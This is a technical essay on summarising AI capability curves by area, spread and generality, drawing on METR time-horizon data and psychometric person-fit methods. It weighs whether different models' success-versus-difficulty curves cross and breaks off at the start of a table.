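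The arithmetic shows only that a total *can* hide opposite strengths. Whether the totals of real agents do so depends on how much the slopes and shapes of their curves differ. These differences must be measured carefully, because agents that share one slope can appear to have different strengths.

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in METR's results. They compared AI models released before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. On tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes, the success rate rose by 6 percentage points a year before that date and 37 points a year after it. On tasks of under a minute, the yearly gain fell from 10 points to about zero. A Rasch model in which a single ability rises over time predicts much the same pattern, with later gains of 39 points a year on the longer tasks and 2 on the shorter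 ones, so newer models may not have become specialists in harder tasks.

The same increase in ability (θ) raises some success rates more than others. Adding 1 to θ raises a success rate of 50% to 73%, but 95% only to 98% and 5% only to about 12%. The largest gains therefore come on tasks that models solve about half the time, and they shift to harder tasks as models improve.

The Rasch model's prediction was clearly too low only for tasks of over four hours, where success rose by 21 points a year instead of the predicted 13. The newer scaffolds used with newer models could have caused this difference, so Meng and colleagues turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer without a scaffold. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used that estimate to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released after September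 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18% or so. If an older and a newer model had the same total, this effect would tend to make their curves cross, with the newer model ahead on hard problems and behind on the rest.

The effect is modest and uneven. It shrinks by about two-thirds when OpenAI's models are excluded, and it would disappear if hard problems separated strong models from weak ones about a fifth more sharply than the other problems do.

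### The case for a single number

People who use scores often have to rank agents, and a company can't tell from two crossing curves which model to buy. A single number might therefore seem unavoidable, even if it hides something.

Ranking A and B requires weighting the difficulty levels, and a benchmark average gets its weights from the mix of tasks someone chose for the benchmark. A company that knows its own work can choose better weights. If 60% of its tasks are at level 1 and 10% are at each of the other levels, it can expect A to succeed at 75% of all its tasks and B at 55%. Each agent's score is still a single number, but readers can see what mix of work it applies to and object if that mix is wrong.

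A buyer who cares only about success can sometimes narrow the choice without setting weights. For example, an agent with success rates of 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.4 dominates both A and B, so the buyer can rule them both out.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (the y is the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress) that capability measures, like school test scores, give a rough order but not reliable distances. This is reasonable when one model is better than another across the board, as Lewis notes tends to be the case. But when two agents' curves cross, even their order depends on how much weight each difficulty level gets.

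A single number is most useful for comparing models that are far apart in overall capability. Ho and colleagues' capability scores predicted METR's time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their models ranged from early ones that fail most benchmarks to GPT-5, so the differences in overall level were much larger than the differences in shape. Today's leading models span a much narrower range, which makes a single number less reliable for choosing between them.

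### Ties and near-ties

Exact ties in area would be rare if areas could be measured with unlimited precision, but benchmark scores are coarse. Agents that solve between 30 and 40 tasks on a 50-task benchmark can have only 11 different scores. If ten agents each had an equal chance of getting any of these scores, the chance that at least two would tie is about 99.85%.

Ties also occur at the top of the Epoch index, which combines many benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. The year before, Ho and colleagues had found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than five months of progress at the rate they estimated. Most of these scores have margins of error, so a narrow lead may be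 a tie or even a small deficit.

The order can also reverse when the areas differ. Suppose A improves until it solves every task at levels 1 to 3. Its average rises to 0.60, ten percentage points above B's, but weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 still put B ahead, by 0.46 to 0.40. Whenever two curves cross, some weights favour one agent and some favour the other, whatever the areas. Curves with equal areas must cross unless they are identical. *A lattice approach to the Beta distribution induced by stochastic dominance* (2021) states the same fact about probability distributions with equal means.

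If A leads in area, the weights have to move further from equal before B overtakes it. When levels 1 to 3 each have a weight of 1 and levels 4 and 5 each have a larger weight, any increase puts B ahead of the original A, but B overtakes the improved A only when levels 4 and 5 each count more than about 1.6 times as much as the others. An evaluator who reports a narrow lead could publish this break-even ratio with it, so that readers can judge whether their own weights would reverse the order.

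A model can lead overall but trail on one kind of task. When GPT-6 Astra was the sole leader of the Epoch index, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering benchmarks alone. This reversal comes from a change in the kind of task, not its difficulty, so it isn't evidence that the models' response curves cross.

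## Measuring the shape of the curve: slope, spread and generality

Agents A and B both have an area of 2.5 levels, although A is better at easy tasks and B at hard ones. A second number, measuring how gradually success falls as tasks get harder, would distinguish them. This could be the slope, but slope works well only for smooth curves, whereas spread works for any curve with a finite area.

### Slope

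METR fits each agent's curve with a formula that allows only one slope, β, to describe how success falls as difficulty rises. Measured curves are often too jagged for a single slope to describe. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) plots such a curve for repdiff, a program that continues letter series by looking for arithmetic progressions. Its success repeatedly rises and falls as difficulty increases.

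A researcher could instead measure the slope where the success rate passes through one half, but the result then depends on only a small part of the curve. Agent C, with success rates of 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, falls by 0.4 per level where it first passes through one half. At the same success rate, A falls by 0.6 per level and B by about 0.1. C is therefore closer to A than to B on this measure, even though C solves half of the hardest tasks and A solves none.

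*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* used this kind of slope in 2018 as a stand-in for how general an AI system is. Its data came from about 40 techniques for playing Atari games and 23 programs from a 2015 competition for general video-game players. The slopes barely correlated with ability (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition), which reassured the researchers that systems had not become less general as they got better at these games. But some of the curves had as few as four points, so the slopes are rough estimates.

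The same paper proposed a formula that does not need a slope. It divides 1 by the sum of the variances of an agent's results at each difficulty level. A step curve has no variance within any level, so its value is infinite. But the value is also infinite for an agent that fails every easy task and solves every hard one, because the formula ignores the order of the levels.

Taking the variance over all tasks at once is no better, because the variance of pass-or-fail results depends only on their average, as Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*. If an agent solves a share m of the tasks, the variance is m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for both A and B.

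### Spread

The 2021 definition uses the area Ψ and a second quantity, the first moment M, in which each success counts in proportion to its difficulty:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

M/Ψ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves, if the tasks are evenly spread along the axis. For a step curve this average is half the area, since the successes fill the range from 0 to Ψ. Any other curve with the same area has some of its successes further to the right, and so a larger M. Spread, S, measures the excess, and generality, Γ, is its reciprocal:

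S = √(2M − Ψ²)

Γ = 1/S

To apply this to A and B, we treat each level as an interval of width one, so level 1 runs from 0 to 1 with its midpoint at 0.5. A's first moment is then 0.5 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 0.9 + 2.5 × 0.6 = 3.35, and its spread is √(6.70 − 6.25), or about 0.67.

| | Step ending at 2.5 | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area Ψ | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| First moment M | 3.125 | 3.35 | 5.65 | 5.75 |
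| Average difficulty solved | 1.25 | 1.34 | 2.26 | 2.30 |
| Spread S | 0 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 2.29 |
| Generality Γ | infinite | 1.49 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Spread puts C next to B, where the slope had put it closer to A.

For a curve that falls from 1 to 0 without rising, spread is the standard deviation of the agent's limit. Suppose again that this limit, T, varies between occasions, and that ψ(h) is the chance that T exceeds h. The average of T is the area, Ψ. The average of T² is 2M, because T² is the integral of 2h from 0 to T, and each h enters that integral with probability ψ(h). The variance of T is the average of T² minus the square of the average of T, which is 2M − Ψ², and spread is its square root. A's limit is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so its average is 2.5 and its variance is 0.1 × 1.5² + 0.3 × 0.5² + 0.6 × 0.5² = 0.45. The square root is 0.67, as before.

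For a logistic curve, spread is about 1.81/β, so it gives the same information as the slope, β. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 has a β of about 0.6 and a spread of 3.0 in natural-log units, or a factor of about 20 in task length. Like the area, spread depends on the scale of the axis. If the axis showed hours instead of their logarithm, the spread would be infinite for any slope of 2 or less.

Spread also depends on where the test stops. If a sixth level were added and B still solved 0.4 of the tasks there, B's spread would rise from 2.25 to 2.70, while A's would stay at 0.67.

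Area and spread determine an agent's total under any weights that change by the same amount from each level to the next. For example, the weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 equal 5.5 − h at the midpoints of the levels, so A's total is 5.5Ψ − M = 13.75 − 3.35 = 10.4, the same as adding its levels one by one. If two agents have the same area, the one with the smaller spread has the higher total whenever the weights fall by equal steps.

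Other weights require the whole curve. An agent with success rates of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 has the same area and the same spread (about 1.75) as one with 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The second agent is better at levels 1 and 4 and worse at levels 2 and 3.

### A version from −1 to 1

Spread is measured in units of difficulty, so a value from a maze test cannot be compared directly with one from a letter test. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues therefore compare each agent's curve with three reference curves that have the same area Ψ and the same range of difficulties, 0 to q. A step curve should get a normalised generality of 1, a flat line 0, and a reversed step, where the agent fails all the easy tasks and solves all the hard ones, −1. The squared spreads of these curves are 0, Ψ(q − Ψ) and 2Ψ(q − Ψ), respectively.

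The formula in the paper does not work as printed. It includes the square root of a quantity that is negative for every agent with less spread than a flat line, and most agents in the paper are of this kind. For A the quantity is (0.45 − 6.25)/6.25 = −0.93, which has no real square root. Leaving out the root gives the range that the paper describes:

γ = 1 − S² / [Ψ(q − Ψ)]

With q = 5, A gets 0.93 and B gets 0.19. Another possible fix is to take the root of the absolute value and then restore the sign, which gives 0.96 and 0.44. Both versions give the same ranking among agents with equal area and range, but the averages the paper reports could be on either scale.

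A negative value means the average difficulty of the tasks an agent solves is above the middle of the range. Substituting the definition of S makes this clearer, because the formula becomes (q − 2M/Ψ)/(q − Ψ). The 2021 paper calls such agents "abstruse".

### The 2021 results

The researchers applied the measure to people, animals and programs. These are some of the averages, along with the correlation between an agent's normalised generality and its area:

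| Test | Agents | Source of difficulty | Mean generality | Correlation with area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Memory for odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
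| Atari games | 23 AI systems, 1 human reference | Share of systems below the human score | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Competition games | 23 programs | Ranks of the programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The last two averages are high partly by construction, because the difficulty of each game comes from the same systems' results.

In the maze test, each participant had to find routes that collected as many yellow dots as possible in 23 mazes. About 13% of participants had a negative value, and the researchers suggest that some of them used strategies that suit only certain mazes, such as greedily collecting dots. Luck could explain much of this figure. If every participant's true curve were a straight line with an average of one half and a γ of 0.31 (without the root), and the mazes were evenly spaced in difficulty, about 8% would still get a negative value by chance, because 23 passes and failures give only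 a rough estimate of a curve's shape.

The letter-series test reused the results of the 48 people who had taken the C-test and added 12 programs. The people averaged 0.45, and those with larger areas tended to be more general. Repdiff and a similar program, alternate, had large areas but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series built on arithmetic progressions but failed simple series of other kinds. Most programs that gave the same letter every time scored low. The one that always answered "a" did better only because "a" was the answer to a few easy series.

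For object recognition, the researchers used earlier experiments on 1,472 people, five macaques and six neural networks, in which a distorted picture appeared for a tenth of a second and the viewer then chose between two objects. People had the largest area and the highest generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, while every network sometimes scored lower. Pooling so many people is unlikely to explain their lead, because differences between people make a pooled curve more gradual. The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence because it rests on eight groups and a narrow range of difficulty, and the researchers warn that the experiment's design might have produced it.

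The 2021 study also examined whether more capable agents are less general. The psychologist Charles Spearman had found that scores on different mental tests correlated less strongly among people of normal ability (0.47) than among people of low ability (0.78). The study recast this as a question about area and generality, and only one of its 13 analyses showed a clear negative correlation between the two. This result may not settle Spearman's original question, which was about correlations between tests in a population.

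### An argument for shape, with a different formula

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that any sound evaluation of AI must depend on the shape of the curve as well as its average height. They imagine two systems with the same average, one that fails only trivial tasks and one that fails only the hardest. They point out that nobody could use the average alone to predict the systems' scores on a different mix of difficulties. They are right on this point, as A and B show.

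They conclude that an evaluation must recover generality, the reciprocal of spread, but this goes too far, because predicting scores on a new mix of tasks requires the curve itself. The two agents above with a spread of 1.75 have the same area and the same generality, but on a test made up only of level 4 tasks, one would score 40% and the other 50%.

The paper's formula for spread is also different, although a footnote says that it follows the 2021 one:

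S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² · ψ(h) dh, where h̄ = M/Ψ

The spread, S, measures how far in difficulty the solved tasks lie from the average solved task. It therefore grows with the range of difficulties an agent covers, even if the agent solves every task in that range. For a step curve ending at difficulty L, S² is L³/12.

| Curve | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, 2025 formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step ending at 1 | 0 | 0.29 |
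| Step ending at 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Step ending at 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Step ending at 4 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Agent A | 0.67 | 1.32 |
| Agent B | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Under the 2025 formula, A would become less general if it stopped making mistakes at levels 2 and 3, which would turn its curve into a step ending at 3. An agent that solved everything on the first four levels would rank below B in generality. Cutting an agent's success rate to a quarter at every difficulty would double its generality.

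The curve's height at h is the chance that the agent's limit is at least h. The problem arises because the formula treats that height as the chance that the limit is exactly h. Dhar and colleagues could use the 2021 formula instead without changing their argument for looking at the curve's shape.

### Does the number measure generality?

"Generality" has several meanings. In one definition, Dhar and colleagues use it for average performance over all tasks, the kind of number they later call insufficient. In AI governance it usually means breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as an agent's ability to operate effectively across different roles, contexts and tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade it in five steps by the number and variety of tasks.

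The 2021 number measures breadth only indirectly. An agent that neglects a whole subject should fail some of its easy tasks, which lowers the left end of the agent's curve. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* illustrates this with a calculator that can multiply only even numbers, which nobody would call general. An ordinary calculator counts as general for multiplication, though it fails when the numbers have too many digits.

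An ordinary calculator has a perfect step curve and infinite generality on a test of only multiplication, even though it can't translate a sentence. A mixed test can also be misleading. If all the easy tasks are arithmetic and all the hard ones are translation, an agent that knows only arithmetic gets a step curve.

A low γ is just as ambiguous. A flat curve at 0.5, which has a γ of 0, could come from an agent that solves all the arithmetic and none of the translation, from an unsuitable difficulty scale, or from random slips. The examiner can check these explanations by scoring each subject separately, ranking the tasks on another difficulty scale, and repeating the same tasks to see whether the results change.

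The rats each had to pick out a new odour from up to about 70 they had already met, and most had nearly flat curves, which means low generality. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues question the assumption that a rat has a memory capacity beyond which its performance collapses. The low value is therefore evidence about the difficulty scale, and it would be odd to take it as a sign that the rats were specialists.

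They also tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two measures of difficulty. The first was based on how many similar flowers belong to another species, and the most general program by this measure was a kind of decision tree. The second was based on how many conditions a decision tree needs to classify the flower, and the most general program was then a support vector machine, which separates species by drawing boundaries between them. The correlation between generality and area was −0.32 with the first measure and 0.11 with the second. Generality therefore measures how well a program's results agree with the chosen difficulty scale.

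### Person-fit analysis

Psychometricians have long measured much the same thing, which they call person-fit analysis, to find test-takers whose scores may not be trustworthy. One simple method counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of tasks where the person failed the easier and passed the harder. *Contrasting multistage and computer-based testing* gives a version that adjusts for test length by dividing the count by r(L − r), where L is the number of tasks and r the number solved.

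Suppose A and B attempt ten tasks at each level, and each pairing of a failure with a success at the same level counts as half an error. A has 22.5 errors out of a possible 625, or 0.036, and B has 252.5, or 0.404. Doubling these fractions and subtracting the results from 1 gives 0.93 and 0.19, the values of γ given earlier. The match is exact whenever the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, because both measures then depend only on how many tasks the agent solved and how difficult they were on average. With uneven spacing the measures can differ, because the Guttman count uses only the order of the tasks, while the 2021 measure also uses how far apart their difficulties are.

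The two fields interpret the result differently, though. The 2021 paper treats it as a possible sign of a specialist, while *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing, cheating and an unusual approach to the questions as possible causes of a strange pattern on a test such as a maths exam.

Many person-fit methods also allow for chance. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) describes *l*z, one of the most popular, which uses item response theory to check whether a person's answers are less probable than expected for someone of that ability. An ordinary, gently sloping curve passes this test, although its spread is well above zero. The result depends on the fitted model, so the method may flag an agent just because it finds different tasks hard than the model predicts.

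*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) applied a related statistic to language models on medical benchmarks, treating each model's results on each topic as one record. Low-ability records were much more likely to be anomalous. Most low-ability records with at least three correct answers to very hard questions, defined as those that fewer than a fifth of the models got right, fell below the threshold for misfit. The researchers attribute the anomalies mainly to sensitivity to question format. Lucky guesses would leave a similar pattern, and repeating the same questions in a different format would help distinguish the two explanations.

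## Whether the curves of real AI systems cross

In METR's December 2025 results, the curves of two AI models seemed to cross. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest so far, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that Opus 4.5 was better mainly on longer tasks.

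Codex-Max had a much shorter 50% horizon. METR put it at 2 hours 42 minutes in November, and in January METR listed it as 2 hours 53 minutes on the same suite of tasks. Two horizons determine a fitted curve, so these figures are enough to calculate where the two curves cross. If the models have 50% horizons h₁ and h₂ and slopes β₁ and β₂, the crossing is at the task length t for which

log t = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

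The slopes are about 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for Codex-Max. With the January figure, the curves cross at 49 minutes, where both models have a predicted success rate of 74%. With the November figure, they cross at 46 minutes.

### What happened to the crossing

METR then tested both models on its enlarged suite. Opus 4.5's horizons rose to 5 hours 20 minutes (50%) and 42 minutes (80%), and Codex-Max's to 3 hours 57 minutes and 41 minutes. Opus 4.5 was now ahead at both success rates. These are the success rates that the fitted curves predict:

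| Task length | Opus 4.5, old suite | Codex-Max, old suite | Opus 4.5, new suite | Codex-Max, new suite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 96% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 85% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 70% | 76% | 75% |
| 4 hours | 53% | 43% | 55% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% | 20% | 32% | 25% |

The curves still cross, now at about 35 minutes, but Codex-Max's largest lead on short tasks shrinks from 3.5 percentage points to one. Leads this small are very hard to confirm. If each model attempted its own random sample of tasks, each would need about 600 tasks of similar length for a 3.5-point lead to exceed the 95% margin of error, and about 5,000 for a one-point lead. The enlarged suite has 228 tasks of all lengths.

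These figures also predate March 2026, when METR removed its penalty on steep slopes, a change that generally raised 80% horizons. The two models' 80% horizons differed by only a minute, so the change could have put either model ahead.

The 80% horizon is also a poor measure of performance on short tasks. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limitations, explained that the fitted formula has only two parameters, so a model that gets better at tasks it solves 20% of the time can have its 80% horizon fall. A model that improved only on long tasks would then seem to have become worse on short ones, and its curve could cross a rival's for that reason alone. Failures on trivial tasks also flatten the curve. On the old suite, Codex-Max solved every task of under a minute, but Opus 4.5 did not. Opus 4.5 also solved only about a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long, but about half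 of those between four and 16 hours. A steadily falling curve cannot match those results. The dip may reflect the kind of task more than its length, since most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were in cybersecurity.

A curve with a freer shape avoids some of these problems. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never rises and assumes nothing else about its shape. Under this fit, Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon than Codex-Max at both success rates, with 1.5 hours against 52.5 minutes at 80% and 3.7 hours against 1.9 hours at 50%.

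But the order of other pairs reverses between the 50% and 80% horizons in the same refit. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet both have 50% horizons of about an hour, with o1 very slightly ahead, but Sonnet's 80% horizon is 22 minutes and o1's is six. In METR's standard fit, Sonnet leads at both levels, so the choice of curve affects which models appear to cross. Gulyas found that isotonic regression predicted held-out results better than the logistic curve, with a mean squared error about 8% lower. METR did not name it among the methods that predicted well when whole families of similar tasks were missing, which is a harder test.

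### A wider crossing in 2026

A larger gap appeared in April 2026, when METR added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its 50% horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, compared with 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon was longer, at 90 minutes compared with 70. The fitted curves cross at a task length of about two hours. Gemini is five to six percentage points ahead on tasks of around half an hour and about 19 points behind on 16-hour tasks.

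This crossing appeared after the March correction, so the old penalty can't explain it, but it depends heavily on a few short tasks. In METR's edited record, without the failures on tasks under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of nine hours and an 80% horizon of just over two hours, both longer than Gemini's. The same edit might lengthen Gemini's 80% horizon too, though Gemini's steeper curve suggests it had fewer short failures to remove.

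Opus 4.6 failed those tasks, and Gemini may well be more reliable on work that takes a person a few minutes. But these failures are little evidence of how the models compare on tasks of 70 to 90 minutes, where the two 80% horizons lie. An evaluator would need to compare their results on tasks of about that length to find out which model is better there.

### How far a crossing point can move

The formula for the crossing point divides by the difference between the slopes, so when the slopes are nearly equal, a tiny change in either can move the crossing very far. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* gives an extreme example. It compares each model's fitted curve with a curve for the people METR had timed, some of whom had failed their tasks. GPT-5 was ahead of the people on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and behind them on longer ones.

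For Opus 4.5, the same calculation gave a crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The author warned against taking this figure seriously. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing would move to 36 minutes.

The comparison with people is also weak because, as METR notes, the people it timed often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The post's author accepts that they may have lacked incentives to persist. GPT-5's curve may therefore really cross the human curve, but 4.5 hours is a doubtful estimate of where. The gaps between two curves at task lengths both agents have attempted are more informative than the point where the curves meet.

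### Puzzles with a complexity dial

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in kind as well as length. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never place a disk on a smaller one. Three disks take at least 7 moves, and ten take at least 1,023. The other puzzles were a game of jumping checkers, a river crossing and a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks.

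The researchers, who worked at Apple, compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that don't. The pairs included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share the same base model. On the simplest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. On puzzles of medium complexity, the reasoning models were clearly ahead, and on the most complex ones both failed completely. The researchers also found that on the simple puzzles the reasoning models often reached the right solution early and then went on to explore wrong ones, which is a plausible cause of the reversal there.

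Most of the criticism concerned the models' complete failure on complex puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a full list of moves for a large tower can exceed a model's output limit. When he instead asked several models for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote one. He also noted that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat that holds three people, yet the test counted every attempt at those versions as a failure.

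A rerun partly supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so they didn't have to produce the whole list of moves at once. The models still had trouble at around eight disks, which suggests that output limits were only part of the problem. On the river puzzle, when the researchers used only solvable versions, models solved some with more than 100 pairs.

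These objections affect the right-hand end of the curves but not the crossing, because it occurs on small, solvable puzzles with short answers. The evidence for the crossing is limited instead by sample size, since each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. If two versions both succeed about 90% of the time, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so a small lead at one size could easily be luck. A lead that recurs across several sizes and puzzles is more convincing.

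The experiment is probably the best of these examples of a crossing, because the reasoning versions had a large advantage at medium complexity and their disadvantage on easy puzzles has a known mechanism. But it compares two ways of running very similar models from early 2025, so it doesn't show that the curves of leading models from different companies cross in the same way.

### One slope for every model

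The main evidence against crossing comes from METR's comparison of curves. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, reports 80% horizons about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.86. If every model had exactly that slope, the fitted curves would never cross.

The measured ratios vary around five. A commenter on the *444 billion minutes* post listed them for 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and they ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no steady trend. Grok 4 had a ratio of 7.1, an updated DeepSeek-R1 had 8.5 and Opus 4.5 had 10.6. The post's author replied that a regression on the OpenAI models found a statistically significant but noisy trend towards flatter curves.

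These differences in slope did not help METR predict results on unseen families of tasks. When METR pulled every model's slope towards the average, the predictions improved as the pull became stronger, and a single shared slope did best on both measures of error. METR concluded that the noise added by estimating a separate slope for each model outweighs the benefit.

This is good evidence that most of the differences between the fitted slopes are noise, but it doesn't prove that the true slopes are equal. Suppose the true slopes vary between models with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the suite measures each one with a standard error of 0.2. The expected squared error is then 0.04 for separately estimated slopes and 0.01 for a single average slope. The best weighted average of the two would have an error of 0.008, which is so close to 0.01 that METR's test could easily miss the improvement,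 even though the true curves cross.

The shared slope might also predict better because it reduces the effect of a fault in the formula. A few slips on trivial tasks can badly distort a model's own slope, but they have much less effect on a slope estimated from all the models together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the shared slope also predicted better than a version METR tried that allows for occasional slips and still gives each model its own slope.

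The test also gives little weight to the ends of the curve. It averages prediction errors over the whole suite, so a real difference confined to the longest tasks would barely change the result. Meng and colleagues found a difference of this kind on hard programming problems, which newer models solved somewhat more often than their results on easier problems predicted. A researcher who wants one reasonable curve per model should probably use the shared slope, but it assumes that the curves don't cross, so it can't be used to look for crossings.

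### How much one factor explains

Results from whole benchmarks are similar. If strong models tend to beat weak ones on nearly every benchmark, a single number can account for most of the variation in scores. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, analysed two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 models and one with 88, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found about 80% for a different set of models and benchmarks. Ho and colleagues' single capability score, fitted to more recent models, explained 71% on average.

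Figures this high make crossings unlikely between models that are far apart, but they are much less informative about close rivals. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models, and everything else that affects a score has a standard deviation of 4.2. General capability then explains 85% of the variance. Among the leading models, the standard deviation of general capability might be only 2.5. If everything else varied as much as before, general capability would explain just 26% of the variance. The same data could therefore show one dominant factor across all models and frequent reversals among the leading ones.

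Those reversals might have nothing to do with difficulty, since a model can lead on mathematics and trail on images however hard the questions are. Benchmark averages can also hide crossings within a benchmark. Even a second factor that separated easy benchmarks from hard ones would be ambiguous, because easy benchmarks distinguish mainly between weak models and hard benchmarks mainly between strong ones. The two groups of benchmarks can therefore seem to measure separate abilities when they measure only one.

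### Telling a crossing from noise

If two agents had identical curves, chance would put different agents ahead at the easy and hard ends about half the time. A leaderboard of 20 models has 190 pairs, so searching it would produce dozens of apparent crossings even if none were real. An evaluator should therefore choose the pair and the two ranges of difficulty in advance, and accept a crossing only if one agent is clearly ahead in the easy range and the other clearly ahead in the hard range.

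Testing whether two curves cross requires a confidence interval for the difference between the agents at each difficulty level. Separate intervals for each agent overstate the uncertainty in that difference, because both agents attempt the same tasks and tend to find the same ones hard. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than its published error bars suggest. But the published intervals can't be combined into an interval for the difference, because METR's bootstrap, as METR describes it, draws tasks independently for each model. An evaluator could get one by drawing the same tasks for both agents in each bootstrap sample and recording the difference in their performance at each level.

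Repeated runs help, but they can't replace a large number of tasks. If two agents attempt the same n tasks k times each, the standard error of the average gap between them is

√[(τ² + v/k) / n]

τ is the standard deviation of the true gap across tasks, and v is the variance of the gap on a single pair of attempts at the same task. Suppose τ = 0.2, v = 0.2, and one agent is five percentage points ahead. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 95% level, an evaluator would need about 750 tasks in that range with one attempt each, or 230 with six attempts each. Even with unlimited attempts, it would take about 125 tasks. Each end of the curve needs this many tasks, and the tasks have to be unrelated.

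METR usually makes six attempts per task, but its whole suite has about as many tasks as this example requires at one end of the difficulty range. Larger gaps need far fewer tasks. With six attempts each, about 15 tasks would be enough to detect a lead of 20 points. The easy end is harder to measure because good agents rarely differ by that much there. METR estimates that measuring success rates of 99% would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair. Otherwise, faulty tasks could lower a reliable agent's measured success rate enough to produce a false crossing.

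## When tasks are difficult in several ways

Claude Opus 4.5's dip on METR's two-to-four-hour tasks may have come from their subject rather than their length, as most of them were about cybersecurity. A difficulty axis puts tasks that are equally hard overall at the same point, even when they need quite different abilities. If the kind of task changes along the axis, an agent that lacks one ability can have a dip in its curve wherever tasks that need that ability are concentrated.

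Suppose an agent solves every task except the chemistry ones. If chemistry makes up half of the tasks at level 3 and a tenth at each of the other four levels, the agent's success rates from level 1 to level 5 are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The curve dips at level 3 because more of the tasks there are in chemistry, not because they are of medium difficulty.

When every difficulty level has an even mix of domains, a weakness in one domain lowers the whole curve and is harder to notice. The 2021 paper on generality gives an invented example of two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items. One does well on the easy items and falls off sharply as they get harder. The other fails every item from one of the four domains, at low, medium and high difficulty, and is about equally inconsistent at all three levels. If each domain supplied a quarter of the items at every level, an agent that failed every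 item in one domain could not score above 0.75 at any level. Drawing a separate curve for each domain would reveal the weakness.

This works as long as each task belongs to a single domain, but many tasks don't. Working out a drug dose, for example, takes both medical knowledge and arithmetic.

### Two demands on a grid

For tasks like these, an examiner can give each task two difficulty numbers, one for each demand, and plot success on a grid. This invented agent reasons well but knows little:

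| | Reasoning 1 | Reasoning 2 | Reasoning 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
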